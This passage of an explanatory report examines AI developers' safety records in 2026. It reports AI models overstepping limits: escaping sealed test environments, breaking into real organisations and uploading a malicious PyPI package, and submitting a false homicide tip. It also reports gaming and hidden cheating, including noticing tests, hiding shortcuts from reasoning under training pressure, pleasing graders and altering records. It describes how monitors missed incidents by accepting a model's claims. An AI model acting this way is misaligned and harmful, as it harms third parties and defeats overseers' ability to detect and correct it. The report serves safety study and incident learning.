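| Hijacking by new attacks | Automated search for attacks tailored to the model | Held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones |

The safeguards apparently respond more to how a request sounds than to what the work could do. Ten tasks are too few to give an exact refusal rate, since a model that refused a quarter of such requests would still have about a 6 per cent chance of refusing none of the ten. But GLM-5.2 clearly does not refuse this kind of work reliably.

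Refusing more requests does not always make a model safer, because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after leading American models declined to help.

Part of the gap also reflects how the companies distribute their models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on. Z.ai's own service might have blocked more requests. The test is still a fair way to judge the decision to publish the weights, since anyone who downloads the model runs it without the company's filters.

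Z.ai is four years older than DeepSeek, and its GLM-5.2 was more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models that CAISI tested. That fits the idea that experience helps, but a comparison of two companies is very weak evidence. GLM-5.2 also achieved its perfect record only against public attacks, which developers can train against. It did worse than American models against new attacks, and finding unfamiliar faults is the harder part of safety competence.

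Even these results may overstate how safe the models are. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

### Can rules replace published frameworks?

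Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek publish much less about safety than the leading American developers. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of them had published a safety framework by June 2026. Z.ai did not report its own results for GLM-5.2 on safeguards, hijacking or hacking. However, the experts who graded the institute's AI Safety Index praised Alibaba for disclosing its model's tendency to misbehave, and thought it had dealt properly with an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission.

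The index says each of the three companies has a rating that "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". It adds that leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity".

A defender of the Chinese approach could reply that a binding rule is worth more than a voluntary promise, because a company can't rewrite a law when a competitor gets ahead. The leading American developers have weakened their commitments to pause. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration for services that are offered to the public and could influence public opinion. Regulators may therefore have test results that outsiders never see.

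To address this objection, the index gave its graders a guide to Chinese laws and standards so that they would not judge the companies purely by American and European habits. Some of the grades support the defence. In the current harms category, where grades depend more on how models behave than on what companies publish, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, well above Meta's D- and xAI's F.

But DeepSeek works under the same national rules and got only a D- in that area. Its overall score was little more than half that of the other two. The rules alone cannot explain this difference, so the companies' own skill or effort must matter as well. In CAISI's jailbreak test, published just over two years after the Interim Measures took effect, DeepSeek's R1-0528 also answered nearly every malicious request. Rules written for public services inside China may do little for people who download the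 weights elsewhere.

A regulator can force a company to check for known dangers, but in a field this new, somebody also needs the competence to notice dangers that aren't on the list yet. The inspectors who supervised ValuJet had plenty of rules and still fell behind the airline. Chinese regulators could develop this competence themselves, which would make a company's lack of a published framework matter less.

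### Does state money buy patience?

DeepSeek seems patient. Its managers told investors that research would come before short-term profit, and the investors accepted a five-year lock-up, according to a report by the Information carried in Emirates 24|7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*. This patience probably comes more from Liang, who controls the company and put in the most money, than from the state fund.

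The Chinese government's aims could also reduce the pressure to race. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not trying to build artificial general intelligence (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). If so, they have less reason than Silicon Valley to push for the most powerful model as soon as possible.

But they have other reasons to hurry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment, with sustained state support. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, China's cabinet has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". A company that serves this goal has to get people abroad to use its models, and publishing the weights is the quickest way to do that. State money can let a company take its time,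 but it can just as easily pay for low prices and fast expansion.

The best test so far came in August 2026, when Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks and gave selected security partners access while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws, and by its own measurements GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one hacking benchmark. The company faced competition, including from the Chinese company Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on an exploit-building test on which GLM-5.2 had scored 21 per cent (CAISI). Z.ai recognised a hazard in its own product and paused, which xAI did not do with Grok 4.

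The delay lasted only two weeks, though, and Z.ai then released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most capable hacking models permanently behind a registration system. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used GLM-5.3 after the release. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest open model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. If that is right, better safeguards could not have achieved much, and the delay mainly gave defenders a short head start.

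The two-week delay came from a listed company, so it does not show what a government would do. A government's willingness to wait probably depends on who would be harmed by a mistake. A serious accident at the Barakah nuclear plant would have contaminated the Emirates' own coast and ended its nuclear programme, whereas an openly published model can harm people in other countries. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The Emirates had more reason to keep its own reactor idle than China's government has to delay a model mainly to protect foreign banks.

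## Errors at experienced AI developers in 2026 and what newcomers can learn from them

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the three highest scores in the July 2026 AI Safety Index. Between July and October, all three disclosed mistakes in their own testing or training. The leading developers still make such mistakes after years of work, so a newcomer may be less far behind them than it seems. But they also found and explained these mistakes, which a newcomer might not be able to do.

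### Break-ins during hacking tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

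In each case the model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. An outside company, Irregular, ran the test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner.

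Claude Mythos 5 caused the most concern. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into several accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

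Anthropic's first search missed another group of runs with internet access. Staff discovered them in August while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR, and one contained a fourth break-in that had gone unnoticed since January. The investigation was therefore useful before METR reported any findings. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

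Anthropic also had to correct its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them mainly as operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on those statements. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Making the systems look more real had little effect on the model's behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly.

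Anthropic paused its hacking tests, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation and built a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes these changes, says the company had relied largely on one layer of defence. Uber's self-driving unit had made the same mistake when it relied on a single operator to stay alert.

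The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, had a similar incident without any misconfiguration. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its standard practice in such tests. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The three incidents in Anthropic's first report involved six of 141,006 runs, but the two rates are not comparable because Anthropic's runs included other models and many may never have had an internet connection. AISI exposed the hazard within a few dozen runs, while Anthropic had evidence of it in its files for months before anyone looked.

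### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's second account concerns an automated test on 18 July in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a made-up sighting of a suspect.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. It had not prohibited filling in forms, a danger it had not anticipated.

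Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). By then 72 days had passed. The police had not investigated the tip because it had been marked as spam, but they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases, such as ones in which models ran commands on a server through a software flaw or worked around a restriction to reach data. Some involved US government websites. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, which seems fair for the cases it describes. The delay is more worrying, because the same gap in monitoring could have let something worse go unnoticed.

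At the end of August, Anthropic made isolation the default for hacking tests. More than a month later, it extended the precaution to tests that looked harmless, switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Google's error occurred in training. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating, such as a plan to pass a test without doing the task. If training penalizes a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may keep cheating and just learn not to mention it.

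Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, language associated with cheating fell by 61 per cent while signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

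Google measured the effect in a small existing run that had not contributed to any product. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, though two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a bigger model. A developer that looked only at the reasoning would have seen mentions of shortcuts fall by 61 per cent and might have thought the training had worked.

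Google uses the episode to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anthropic has the same policy but also broke it by accident. In spring 2026 it found that a fraction of its training runs had trained on the model's reasoning, and traced the problem to several software misconfigurations. Both companies knew the rule but broke it because their systems did something their staff had not intended.

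### Lessons that fit on a page

A newcomer can copy many of the remedies immediately. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a set of rules, and has published them. The most useful are simple:

- Keep hacking tests off the internet by default, and check the connection before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape from the test environment beforehand, under close supervision and without internet access.
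- Make sure that the exercise has a solution. A model with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way out of bounds.
- State the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Give a monitor the rules of the exercise and let it stop the run.

Another rule, drawn from Google's experience, is to check which parts of a model's output a training penalty can affect. These remedies are easy to pass on even though they were hard to discover, like the Iranian centrifuge engineers' need for fabric gloves. Anthropic believes that its four break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A newcomer that follows the first rule could therefore avoid the most harmful of these accidents without any experience of its own.

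A newcomer still has to follow a published rule every time, including when a contractor runs the test. Anthropic meant to isolate its environments and keep training away from the models' reasoning. A newcomer can learn from the rule what to check, but not which line of its own code is wrong.

### What a newcomer has to build itself

Anthropic could investigate its incidents because it had kept the transcripts of its tests. A company that had deleted its transcripts after each test would have found no break-ins, and its public record would look better than Anthropic's. The number of incidents a developer discloses is therefore a poor measure of its competence. A newcomer can easily start keeping transcripts, but it cannot recover those of tests it ran before then.

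Recognising a small anomaly takes more experience. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to please its graders rather than do the work. The company discarded three days of training, corrected the tasks and resumed from an earlier version of the model. The notes did no harm in themselves, and a team under pressure could easily have ignored them.

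Anthropic had been building tools to catch this kind of problem since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to cheat it had detected only late in training. By spring 2026 it was creating training tasks faster than those tools and its staff could check them. The airline ValuJet had similarly outgrown its maintenance oversight. Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month in April, and its checks flagged more than 10 per cent of the tasks for faults. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. A start-up with 60 employees could not reassign that many people, although it would also have far fewer training tasks to check.

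Anthropic has also used its past mistakes for research. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that models had exploited or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this model carried out the attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary comparison models ever did. This is good evidence that removing such tasks makes models safer. A newcomer can use this conclusion but could not have run the experiment without a similar collection of failures.

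### How new abilities make experience obsolete

Some of Anthropic's experience was of little use in 2026. Its pre-release checks did not show how badly Mythos 5 could behave. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real. Weaker models would probably have failed such an exercise harmlessly, so there had been less reason to try one.

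Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents and tested eight models on them. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved, with the models listed roughly from oldest to newest.

| Model | Severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Attempt to escape the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
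| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

Attempts to escape became much less common, as one would expect if the company was learning. Harmful actions showed no such trend, since Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic warns that the results depend on how its automated tester sets up each scenario, so the smaller differences may mean little, but the jump to 82 per cent is too large to dismiss in this way. The record of Opus 4.7 would have been a very poor guide to how Mythos 5 behaved.

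Security measures also became outdated. Anthropic says that by early April its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because it was using so many AI agents internally that its usual access controls no longer sufficed. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. A test environment that has contained every earlier model may therefore fail to contain the next one, and years of successful use could make its owner overconfident.

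The skills Anthropic used to respond, such as tracing a fault through millions of records and stopping work until staff had fixed it, remained useful after the tests became obsolete.

### How developers share experience

Anthropic's July review shows that one developer can learn from another's accident within weeks. After OpenAI published what had happened, Anthropic looked for the same hazard in its own files and later turned the attack into a test for its models. Anthropic has also released the full transcript of Mythos 5's break-in, but its October disclosure left out the names of the affected organisations and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

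Developers also share lessons more formally through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Much of that exchange is confidential, so a newcomer has to join to benefit, and outsiders cannot judge how well it works. Anyone can use Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations, or Petri, a tool from Anthropic that automatically probes a model for bad behaviour. Anthropic now uses a more elaborate version of Petri in its own tests than the one it first released.

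Researchers also share ideas across companies. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a bad trait more common. Its authors come from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research.

External evaluation of AI developers falls short of the peer review that nuclear operators practise through the World Association of Nuclear Operators and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Those two bodies cannot close a plant, but a nuclear regulator can. The British and American government institutes test AI models by agreement and cannot order a company to delay a release. AI evaluators also usually test the model rather than inspect the company, and few have run a frontier model for the public. Companies may be reluctant to let a competitor's engineers examine their training methods.

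METR's investigation of Anthropic comes closest to a nuclear inspection. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. But the investigation followed an accident, and Anthropic could have declined it. A newcomer with more to hide would be less likely to invite such an inspection.

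Evaluators also have too little time and equipment. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some now get days rather than weeks to examine a model before its release. Testers often share one connection to the model and quickly reach its usage limit. Testing is also becoming more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a harder hacking test would require information about unpublished software flaws, which costs $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw.

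Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, traces many of these problems to evaluators' dependence on voluntary access: "you have to stay on their good side." The complaints come from people who want more access, and Axios gives no figures for how common the problems are. But the complaints are plausible, because a company in a hurry to launch has little reason to give evaluators more time. A newcomer that plans to rely on outside tests to make up for its inexperience will compete with the largest developers for the same few evaluators.

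Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, since a misaligned model can do harm before its release. The incidents of 2026 support this view, although Apollo would gain business from such testing. Apollo has announced a pilot with OpenAI as a step towards placing evaluators inside the company. These evaluators would learn much more about how a developer works, and could pass general lessons on to other companies if their contracts allow it.

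### Can AI tools shorten the learning?

A newcomer that cannot hire enough experienced people might use AI for some of their work. In Anthropic's large search, an automated filter reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed all of those. At one minute per transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 150,000 hours, or some 85 working years. A small company could probably afford to search its own files in a similar way, since it would have far fewer of them.

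These tools are less reliable in unfamiliar cases. An AI agent also carried out Anthropic's first search, which missed the January break-in. Anthropic later checked whether two of its existing monitors would have caught the other three incidents.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that checks each action beforehand | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% | Blocks 7% |
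| Review of the transcript afterwards | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% | Catches it, but only because the model described the harm itself |

Each monitor would probably have missed one of the three incidents. The reviewing monitor did worst on the most serious one, because it accepted Mythos 5's statements that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of them. Anthropic's newest monitors reliably catch all three incidents, but the company built them afterwards with this kind of failure in mind.

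Using one model to supervise another is also risky because the supervising model may itself be unreliable. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes AI agents that altered records, mislabelled a transcript or tried to shape an evaluation. A newcomer that handed its safety work to such agents would need to check them, and would have fewer experienced people to do it.

Developers can also have good monitoring tools and fail to act on their warnings. Before the incidents, Anthropic's monitors correctly flagged some faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and the tasks stayed in use. Anthropic has since tightened the conditions for dismissing a warning. A newcomer could buy or copy the same monitors, but its reviewers would have seen fewer real faults and would probably find it even harder to tell which warnings are correct.
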